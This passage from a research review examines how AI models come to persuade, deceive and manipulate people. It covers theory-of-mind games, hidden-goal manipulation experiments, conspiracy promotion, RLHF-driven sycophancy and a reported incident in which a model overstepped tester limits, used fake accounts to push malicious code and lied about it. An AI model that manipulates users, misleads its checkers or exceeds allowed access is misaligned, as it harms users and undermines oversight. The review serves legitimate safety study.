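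More recent models seem to supply even more facts without being asked to. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test that gave a newer model the 2025 study's persuasion instruction and 60 of its issues. The model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, about 2.9 times the 2025 average. The two studies differed in other ways, so the newer model may not fully explain the difference. In the contest with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model, which is hard to reconcile with the blog commenter's claim that it is much worse at persuading people than older models.

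### Reading a listener

None of this shows that a model can work out what would persuade a particular person. A salesman who lists every feature of a car will sell some cars, but a better one finds out what the customer needs, such as room for three children and a seat that suits a bad back.

Personal information about the listener has helped models surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues put the person's opinion and reasons in the instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, and used those details to choose between possible replies. These three methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports more mixed results across the literature. Messages tailored to personality or values sometimes beat generic ones, but other large studies found little gain over a good general instruction. It also describes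 experiments in which a chatbot's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on how much they donated.

These results concern information the model has before a conversation starts. During the conversation, it can also learn from the person's replies. Conversations in the 2025 study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, but this may not be due to adaptation, because a conversation also gives the model room for far more facts. When Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message that answered the person's own stated reasons, it worked about as well. The back-and-forth may add little once the model has the person's reasons and enough space to answer them.

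A direct test of the ability to read a listener needs a task in which facts alone aren't enough to win. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called MindGames. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to understand what others believe and want, and "planning theory of mind" means using that understanding to change what someone does.

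In MindGames, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals. In a game about AI policy, for instance, each proposal may raise or lower the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader wants the listener to choose proposal A and knows everything about all three. The listener has its own preferences, knows only some of the facts and currently prefers C. It would choose A if it learned two more facts, but B if it learned everything. The persuader can't lie, so it has to find out what the listener knows and wants, then reveal only the facts that would lead the listener to choose A.

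The listener is a simple program that always makes the best choice on the facts it has. It answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, and charm has no effect on it. Luck won't get a persuader far either. Of the nine facts in a game, two are necessary, two are fatal and five are harmless. Someone who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

P(win) = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n].

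The factor in front is the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and the bracket is the chance of including both necessary ones if so. Choosing six facts works best, winning 7.5% of the time.

Human players won 29% of these games, 11 percentage points more than OpenAI's o1-preview model. But when both could see what the listener knew and wanted, the model won 78% of its games and the humans won 22% of theirs. The model was very good at choosing which facts to reveal when it had this information, but it rarely asked the questions that would have uncovered it. Its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for the humans.

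When Moore and colleagues showed o1-preview one example of a well-played game, its success rate rose from about 20% to 60%. When they made it choose explicitly between asking and telling at each turn, the rate reached 80%. Each of these figures comes from only 20 games, and weaker models didn't benefit in the same way. Still, o1-preview seems to have had most of the skill already without regularly using it, so a single example could substitute for thousands of conversations with real people.

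A newer model did no better without such help. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, report that OpenAI's o3 won only 6% of the games in which it had to discover the program's information and preferences. They then replaced the program with people. In one experiment, the people played a role with assigned values, and o3 won 51% of its games while human persuaders won 34%. In another, the people acted on their own values, and o3 won 43% while human persuaders won 37%. Both differences could be chance, but o3 did at least about as well as the human persuaders at a task it had mostly failed with the program.

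It managed this while asking less than one question per game. People often volunteered what they cared about, and they put up with a flood of facts that would have lost it the game against the program. At least in the role-playing experiment, they still almost never chose worse than the program would have, and they sometimes chose better because they were willing to switch to a proposal that suited both sides.

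Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people well without the mind-reading their game requires, which supports the view that ordinary persuasion doesn't need live practice. But o3 did far better when it could see people's values, winning 94% of the games in which people acted on their own, so a model that learned to discover those values for itself might be more persuasive still. The evidence for this is weak, because the 94% comes from 18 games and the improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

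More capable models have improved at part of the task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to give simulated characters particular beliefs without talking to them, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, a player would make Anne believe the coffee machine is still in the kitchen by sending her away before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. However, its results varied more than theirs when the setting changed, for example from a hotel to a hospital. All the models found it easier to create true beliefs than false ones.

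The characters in that test believe whatever they see, so a player can work out their beliefs without asking them anything. The test resembles the version of MindGames in which the persuader can see the listener's mind, where models were already strong. Models are weaker at finding out what a reticent person thinks, and there is less evidence about this. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) tests persuasion tailored to the listener. In one case, the model inferred from a client's complaints about blocked traffic that practical arguments would work better than principles. In another, the model recommended keeping a journal to a client who wanted quick results. Isolated cases like these show that models can adapt to the listener and sometimes fail to, but not how often.

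This weakness probably matters more for manipulation than for argument. The listeners in nearly all these experiments had agreed to a conversation and had little reason to hide what they thought. A fraudster often has to find out what a wary person fears or wants without making them suspicious, and the AI's lead over expert humans is poor evidence that it could do this. But a fraudster who can contact a million people doesn't need to understand any of them well, because he can use the same approach on everyone and wait for the few it works on.

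## Deception and exploitation without dedicated training

A model that argues well might still be poor at deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. Researchers have tested this by giving ordinary models a hidden goal, permission to lie or a list of manipulative tactics.

### Using manipulative tactics and succeeding with them

Akbulut and colleagues ran the broadest test, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could later stake a small bonus on their decision. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

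About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. Another third talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the risky fund, but was told not to deceive them or invent facts. The rest talked with a model that had the same kind of goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. The difference between the two AI groups is therefore roughly the effect of the tactics.

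Instructions to manipulate added surprisingly little. The researchers had another AI model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the tested model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only been given the goal. But the two versions were about equally successful on policy, and both beat the cards on three of four outcomes. Across all three subjects, the researchers report a clear advantage for the manipulative instructions on only two of twelve outcomes.

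Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics, yet people exposed to them were less likely to change their beliefs. Belief change was more likely when the model maligned a group of people or made the listener distrust their surroundings. No tactic was significantly linked to what people did afterwards.

This may mean that Gemini often chose the wrong tactics, as one might expect of a system that knows manipulation only from text. Or it may have turned to guilt mainly when a listener was already resisting, in which case guilt would correlate with failure even if it helped, just as discounts correlated with lost sales in the shop's records. To tell which, researchers would have to assign tactics at random and watch how people react, which is a form of live feedback. Choosing the right tactic for each situation is therefore a skill that practice might well improve. The small difference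 between the two AI groups shows only that using more tactics without knowing which ones work doesn't help much.

Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. Indian participants were more willing to commit to action on health and policy, although the conversations and cards strengthened their beliefs less often. These comparisons measure how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much more effect the AI had than the cards, so some of the difference may come from Indian participants being readier to say yes. Still, a developer who gathered live feedback only from Americans could not assume that what they learned would apply in India.

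The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. On health, the model given only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Participants found the model repetitive on that subject, and the researchers suspect that its safety training made it stick closely to the information it had been given. If so, its poor score reflects the effect of that training as well as a lack of skill.

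### What a hidden goal does on its own

An adviser who secretly works for someone else may not need much skill, because the client already trusts him. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people and GPT-4o. Each participant considered three imaginary situations, either purchases (such as a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a quarrel with a close friend). Each situation came with one good option and three harmful ones, such as a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist.

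Participants rated the options, talked with the AI for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the AI tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature.

The hidden goal made people much more likely to switch to a harmful option. In the emotional situations, they switched in 42.3% of cases with the second version, compared with 12.8% when the AI was trying to help. In the financial situations, they switched in about 62% of cases, compared with roughly 28% or 36% with the helpful AI (the paper gives both numbers). Adding the list of strategies did not visibly raise these rates. With the third version, people switched in 41.5% of emotional cases and 59.6% of financial ones.

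With only about 39 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a ten-point difference between the two manipulative versions. Even the simpler version was given the participant's personality scores and instructions to work out their beliefs, desires and vulnerabilities before replying. So the result shows that a model can manipulate people without being given a list of tactics, but not that it can do so when given only a goal.

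In the financial situations, 13.2% of participants who met the simpler manipulator mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their comments without being asked, compared with 28.9% of those who met the manipulator with extra strategies. The extra strategies seem to have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it more successful. A model that learned from such reactions could drop the tactics that gave it away.

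However, the stakes were imaginary, and someone choosing a tracker for an invented customer has little reason to check the advice. The study is good evidence that people will follow a dishonest adviser they have no reason to distrust, but weaker evidence of how much skill it takes to persuade someone who is spending their own savings. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with physical or mental health conditions to protect them, which may have made the model look less dangerous than it is.

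### Persuading people of something false

True claims usually have better evidence, so a model might be less persuasive when it argues for a falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its likelihood from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against it, typically for five to ten minutes, and the person rated it again. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In three of the experiments, the models were allowed to invent evidence.

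The table shows how many points people's beliefs moved in the direction the model was arguing. There was no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
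| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

On average, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at debunking one. Debunking more often produced large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But people rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and its arguments as stronger, and they trusted AI more afterward. A model can mislead people without live feedback if it can already produce plausible false evidence that they can't check during the conversation.

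Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about 60% less persuasive when promoting a theory. In 15% of these conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the usual size. These figures imply that a little under half of the loss came from the conversations where it didn't argue for the theory, and the rest from weaker persuasion in the others.

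The model could still raise people's belief in false theories by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Psychologists call this paltering, and it is in some ways more worrying than lying. In the experiments that allowed lying, the most accurate quarter of conversations with standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 moved people furthest towards the theories, although its proportion of false claims was about half that of Gemini or Grok. A model's skill at misleading people therefore doesn't seem to come from lying more often.

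Costello and colleagues could reverse the harm, at least immediately. After the first experiment, they told the people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI went through the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Conditions for the correction were close to ideal, since it came within minutes and the second AI had a full record of the first conversation. A correction also does little for a fraud victim who has already sent the money. But someone who wants a false belief to survive contradiction needs a skill that these models did not show, and would get feedback on it slowly.

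People were also more careful in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a model argued against it, but rose by less than nine points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and that rise could be chance. So a model can change what someone thinks without getting them to repeat it. A developer who wanted people to spread a falsehood would have to measure sharing separately, and perhaps train for it too.

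### Wary listeners and newer models

Most people in these studies had no reason to suspect the AI of working against them. Gausen described a harder test by the AI Security Institute, in which 16,000 people played games of deception. Participants held secret information and had an incentive not to share it if the partner they were talking to was an AI. She reported that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting it.

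This is the best evidence so far that a model can manipulate someone who is on guard. It suggests a model needs no special training to get past at least one kind of suspicion. But Gausen gave no success rates in her talk, so the size of the AI's lead is unclear. Losing a game also does much less harm than giving a stranger the password to a bank account, so people may guard a real secret more carefully.

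The institute has also run its deception game with 35 models released from 2024 to 2026, in 5,060 conversations. If the conversations were split evenly, each model had about 145, so its success rate is uncertain by up to eight percentage points either way. This many conversations could reveal a large change over the two years, but couldn't rank models with similar scores.

In the conspiracy experiments, newer models were more persuasive. On average, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved people about 20 points towards a theory, while the standard August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved them 12. No developer is known to have trained any of these models on attempts to deceive people. But the newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation, and the people they talked to were roughly twelve years younger on average.

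The newer models also improved by a similar amount when arguing against the theories, from 13 points to about 20. This looks like a general gain in persuasiveness, for true and false conclusions alike, rather than a separate gain in the ability to deceive. If so, forecasters should expect this kind of deception to improve along with ordinary persuasion, even if models aren't trained for it. Approval ratings may still have contributed to both.

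Games between AI systems provide less direct evidence for the same conclusion. *Among Us* (2025) compared 18 models in a text version of the video game of that name, where impostors try to pass as ordinary crew members. Reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems, were better at deceiving than at detecting deception. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao and Vats, 2026), language models played Mafia, a party game with a similar premise. An AI judge that read the transcripts identified the mafia less accurately in these games than in 28 games played by humans.

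Neither result shows that the models could fool people. The judge may have found the AI players hard to tell apart because they all write alike, innocent or not. Still, the *Among Us* result suggests that a model can get better at deceiving other models through training unrelated to deceiving people.

### Instructed and learned manipulation

In the experiments on money, health and conspiracy theories, researchers told the models what to aim for. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) therefore presents the DeepMind study as research on how people might misuse AI. An instruction gives the model a goal and sometimes a list of tactics, but it doesn't change the model's policy. If an appeal to guilt backfires, the model may try something else with that listener, but the failure won't affect how it behaves in the next conversation.

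Training is different because it reinforces tactics that worked. A model rewarded for successful manipulation could learn when guilt works and when it backfires, and it might find tactics that no textbook describes. It could also learn to manipulate without being asked, as has happened in training on simulated users' ratings. Such a model might keep manipulating people after its operator removed every instruction to do so.

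These studies measure the effect before any practice, which is E₀ in the ideal experiment with two copies of a model. They show that this effect is already large, but not how much live feedback would increase it, because none of them trained a model on the reactions it got.

Refusals can also hide what a model can do. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it tried in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against them instead, and belief fell by 14 points. This reflects the model's willingness, and without its safeguards it might be as persuasive as competing models. GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference. The standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same as the version without safeguards, and was about equally effective.

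A model can also deceive people without being told to. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident from that summer in which a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond what the testers had allowed. It tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. According to Semafor, Anthropic's Claude Mythos set up fake accounts to urge a developer to add the code, then falsely claimed that it had been an innocent mistake.

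The testers had asked the model to solve the challenge but hadn't asked it to lie, so it apparently chose deception as a way to solve it. This doesn't show that it was unusually good at deceiving people. Having fake accounts vouch for one another is an old trick, and a model could have learned it from written descriptions without ever trying it on anyone.

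## What approval ratings teach a model about people

Nearly all the models in these experiments had already learned from people's ratings of their answers. Developers collect these ratings to make answers more helpful, but a rating also records what pleased or convinced somebody. A model could therefore learn something about influencing people from stored ratings, even if its developers didn't intend it.

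### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Suppose a user mentions a false belief, and a language model can either agree (A) or correct it (B). If raters choose A 55% of the time, A scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

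That is a small difference, but training can greatly enlarge its effect. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this trade-off. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. For the two answers in the example,

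new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(0.20β).

Each extra unit of β raises the odds by 22%, and the increases compound. If the model originally agreed with 30% of false beliefs, it ends up like this:

| Strength of training (β) | False beliefs it agrees with |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

The raters were almost evenly split, and none of them asked for a model that nearly always agrees.

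The size of the preference matters even less if a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. With eight otherwise identical answers, an agreeing answer wins whenever at least one of them agrees, which happens 94% of the time.

Real answers differ in other ways too, and a model may not form the habit of agreeing with false beliefs. The shift is largest where the model was undecided, so a model that agreed with only one false belief in a thousand would still agree with fewer than 1% at β = 10. A few decisive rejections can also outweigh many slight preferences. If agreement wins by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons but loses by 95 to 5 in a tenth, correction comes out ahead on average.

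Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They took factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, so on most questions the ratings taught the model to correct the user.

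### What raters rewarded in 2023

Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this preference in real ratings in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They first showed that five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, were sycophantic, meaning they told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The assistants were more positive about an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They sometimes changed a correct answer to a wrong one when the user doubted it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

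The researchers then took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the features with the largest effects, so the 55% in the example is realistic, but people also favoured truthful answers.

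Training on these preferences had mixed effects. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's taste and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat the user's mistakes or follow a wrong suggestion.

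One of their experiments comes closer to testing persuasion. For each of 266 misconceptions, a model wrote 4,096 answers that supported the user's mistake, and a reward model picked the best. Crowd workers then compared this answer with one that corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. These workers were not the people who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Selecting answers with a score built from ratings produced falsehoods that could persuade strangers, although the comparison doesn't isolate how much the selection helped.

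### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make a model better at fooling the people who check its work. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. A reward model scored the answers, and it was fitted either to people's verdicts on similar arguments or to general chat ratings. The researchers had too few ratings of programs, so they rewarded a program for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

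Then 35 experienced readers and ten students who could program judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Readers had three minutes for each answer, programmers had ten minutes, and both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the score | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
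| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chat ratings | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. In the first row, readers ended up doing worse than chance. They found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent than those of the original model, which had sometimes begun by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The programming model learned to write programs that were harder to read but still passed the tests people wrote for them.

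Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this set-up. The software had cut the passages so short that too little text remained to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only reward an argument for sounding right. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

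Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version based on general chat ratings with full passages and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward without getting better at the task. When they went back to shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as reward rose. They did not repeat the tests on people or re-run the other two versions.

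The critique makes it much less likely that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people by default. If a model can find the truth and the reward model can recognise it, being right is probably the easiest way to get a high score. But the original experiment is still evidence about whether a model needs live feedback. Models trained on a stand-in for human judgement became more convincing to real people they had never practised on. Some of that gain was probably better writing, and the experiment's faults may well have inflated it. Still, it arose where neither the model nor its scorer could check the facts, and something similar could easily happen when a rater has only a minute to judge an answer about tax law.

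*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the decisions people made after talking with an assistant in a marketplace task. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) were about equally harmful. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, while vague weasel words misled people less. This is roughly what we would expect if raters punish obvious evasion but can't see what an accurate statement leaves out.

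### Ratings and sycophancy in newer models

Recent studies attribute less sycophancy to ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a lead of 10.6 points. The lead was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries to capture a range of values. Much of this preference for agreement was appropriate because the user was right.

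The averages hide some large differences, though. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. "Human ratings" is therefore too broad a category for forecasters, because what a model learns depends a lot on who is rating and whether they are voting for what they personally like.

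Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, when the models had only copied examples, their scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. However, larger models that had learned from ratings wrote many of the examples, so the small models may have inherited a tendency to agree that ratings had created earlier.

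Either explanation weakens the case that slow feedback is a bottleneck. If sycophancy comes from ratings, stored ratings are enough to teach it. If it comes mainly from example texts, a model can learn it without any human reactions to its own outputs.

Current models are still sycophantic, to very different degrees. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports that 17 models abandoned their stance on 5.3% to 55.7% of topics, and that more capable models tended to do this less often. *FIGS* (2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. GPT-6 Astra gave sycophantic responses in 27% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 49%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. The share of severe failures ranged from 3% for GPT-6 Astra to 21% for Gemini.

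A prompt that stressed facts cut the sycophancy rates of these four models to between 3% and 7%, so they can usually give the honest answer but often don't by default. The same prompt also made them worse at giving people support they deserved. Gemini's failure rate in such cases rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

Those tests are built to provoke sycophancy, so everyday rates may be lower. Willison, a software developer, quotes an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. The study found that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and that these two subjects were exceptions.

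Flattery also changes what people do. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), summarises a *Science* study of 2,405 people by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues. After a single conversation with a flattering AI, participants were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. But participants trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again, so a developer who trained on their ratings would probably make the problem worse.

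### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This seems to have happened at OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several scores at once, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes this score and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment,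 so the clicks may not be the only cause.

Such clicks may favour agreement because ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest in this situation, because the person who wrote a message is likely to share the mistake in it. Hired raters, by contrast, often judge replies to somebody else.

OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up clicks, preferences between answers and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such measures, so the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem. Some expert testers did feel that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called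 this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over such behaviour even when trials with users look good. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

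The episode is good evidence that ordinary users' reactions can push a model towards unhealthy influence over them without anybody wanting it. It's weaker evidence about live feedback, because OpenAI doesn't say whether the clicks were reactions to the version in training or to older ones.

### Approval and directed influence

As NicholasKees says, models get little practice of their own at dealing with people. But ratings show a model how other models' attempts turned out, and in these cases that was enough for it to learn to influence raters somewhat.

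Winning approval is still a different task from changing someone's mind. Suppose a financial adviser wants you to move your savings into a particular fund, and you tell her it looks too risky. The reply most likely to please you is that you're right, but it would lose her the sale. Cheng's participants became surer of what they already thought, and nobody had to overcome their objections. Directed influence means choosing what a person should think or do and getting them to do so even if they resist. A habit of agreeing with people would make a model worse at this when they start out opposed.

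Approval ratings teach a model part of what a manipulator needs. They reward an answer for sounding confident and consistent, and for citing evidence that looks sound to someone with no time to check it. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, this was enough to get attentive, paid readers to accept particular wrong answers. That is fairly close to manipulation, except that the readers had no earlier opinion to give up and the model had no reason to prefer one wrong answer to another.

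Ratings may also teach a model to earn trust through warmth and flattery. A manipulator could later use that trust to recommend something harmful. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, people often followed an AI adviser with a hidden goal, so such trust could be useful to a manipulator. But training only on approval gives a model no incentive to make the harmful recommendation.

It's less clear that ratings teach a model to work out what would persuade a particular person. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points when 14 models were given a profile of the user just before the question. Finding out what a reluctant person fears, and which argument would overcome that fear, takes more than using personal information to agree with them more.

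The usual ratings also leave out most of what happens over time. People typically rate a single answer, so an innocent question that has its effect ten messages later gets no credit for it. They also rate the answer immediately, so the score doesn't show whether they still believed it a month later or sent any money. A developer could fill some of these gaps with other scores, such as sales or ratings from simulated users.

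Raters are also a poor guide to manipulating someone who is on guard, because most of them have no reason to suspect the model of working against them. Their ratings may discourage clumsy tricks, but they don't discourage manipulation that people fail to notice.

Approval ratings would also be a poor guide for a fraudster. A reward model fitted to everyone's ratings will give a low score to a message that convinces one person in fifty and annoys the other 49, even though that message would suit him well.

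Even stored ratings of persuasiveness may add little, judging by the small model that Dalmiere and colleagues trained, though larger gains are possible elsewhere.

Comparing finished commercial models can't show how much approval training contributes to persuasion, because their developers change many things at once. The open models that Yang and colleagues used would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could take copies of one model from just before and just after preference training, tell both to argue for the same conclusions, and test them on people who disagree. If the later copy changed more minds, approval ratings would explain some of the persuasiveness of today's chat models. If it only got better ratings, forecasters could stop treating popularity with users as a warning sign of persuasive skill.

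## What can be learned from recorded conversations and behaviour

Approval ratings record whether people liked an answer, but a developer who wants a persuasive model would rather know whether the answer changed what people thought or did. A lot of stored material records this. Some researchers keep conversations with the listener's opinion before and after, and advertising companies keep their advertisements with the click rates. Engineers call such records logged data. A developer can reuse them without waiting for new reactions, but the people in them were reacting to something that an earlier model or a human wrote.

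### Picking the best of twelve replies

The most direct evidence that records can improve a persuader comes from the 2025 study of 707 political issues by Hackenburg and colleagues. They made a reward model by fitting GPT-4o to the 56,283 recorded conversations. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the listener saw only the highest-scoring one.

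This made two open models 2.32 points more persuasive, from an average effect of 7.3 points. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o or slightly ahead. At most about 1,200 of the recorded conversations were with this small model, so nearly all of its gain came from people's reactions to other models. That is strong evidence against the idea that a model has to practise on people itself. It is weaker evidence that small models are dangerous on their own, because the small model reached 9 points with a large model acting as its editor.

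Commercial models started at 9.8 points and gained only 0.63 on average, although one of them, GPT-4o, had held most of the recorded conversations.

The share of the open models' claims that fact-checking rated as accurate also fell by 2.22 percentage points, while they made 1.15 more claims per conversation. If each claim adds about 0.3 points, the extra claims explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the reward model was probably also selecting better claims or better wording. When the researchers told the larger open model to use made-up information, its inaccurate claims became more common but it was no more persuasive, so the reward model doesn't seem to have selected claims because they were false.

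The editor chose only among replies written under the same instruction, so if the model had been told to use stories, all 12 drafts were attempts at storytelling. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing between instructions as well would work better. They also used their records to estimate which combinations of model, instruction and training were the most persuasive. The 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people in those 500 conversations who had disagreed at the start, the effect was 26.5 points. About 30% of the claims in the 500 conversations were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share.

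### How much selection can add

The gain from choosing among drafts depends on how much the drafts differ and how well the reward model can tell them apart. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, and let *ρ* be the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores. Then, if both follow a normal distribution,

expected gain = ρ × s × M(n),

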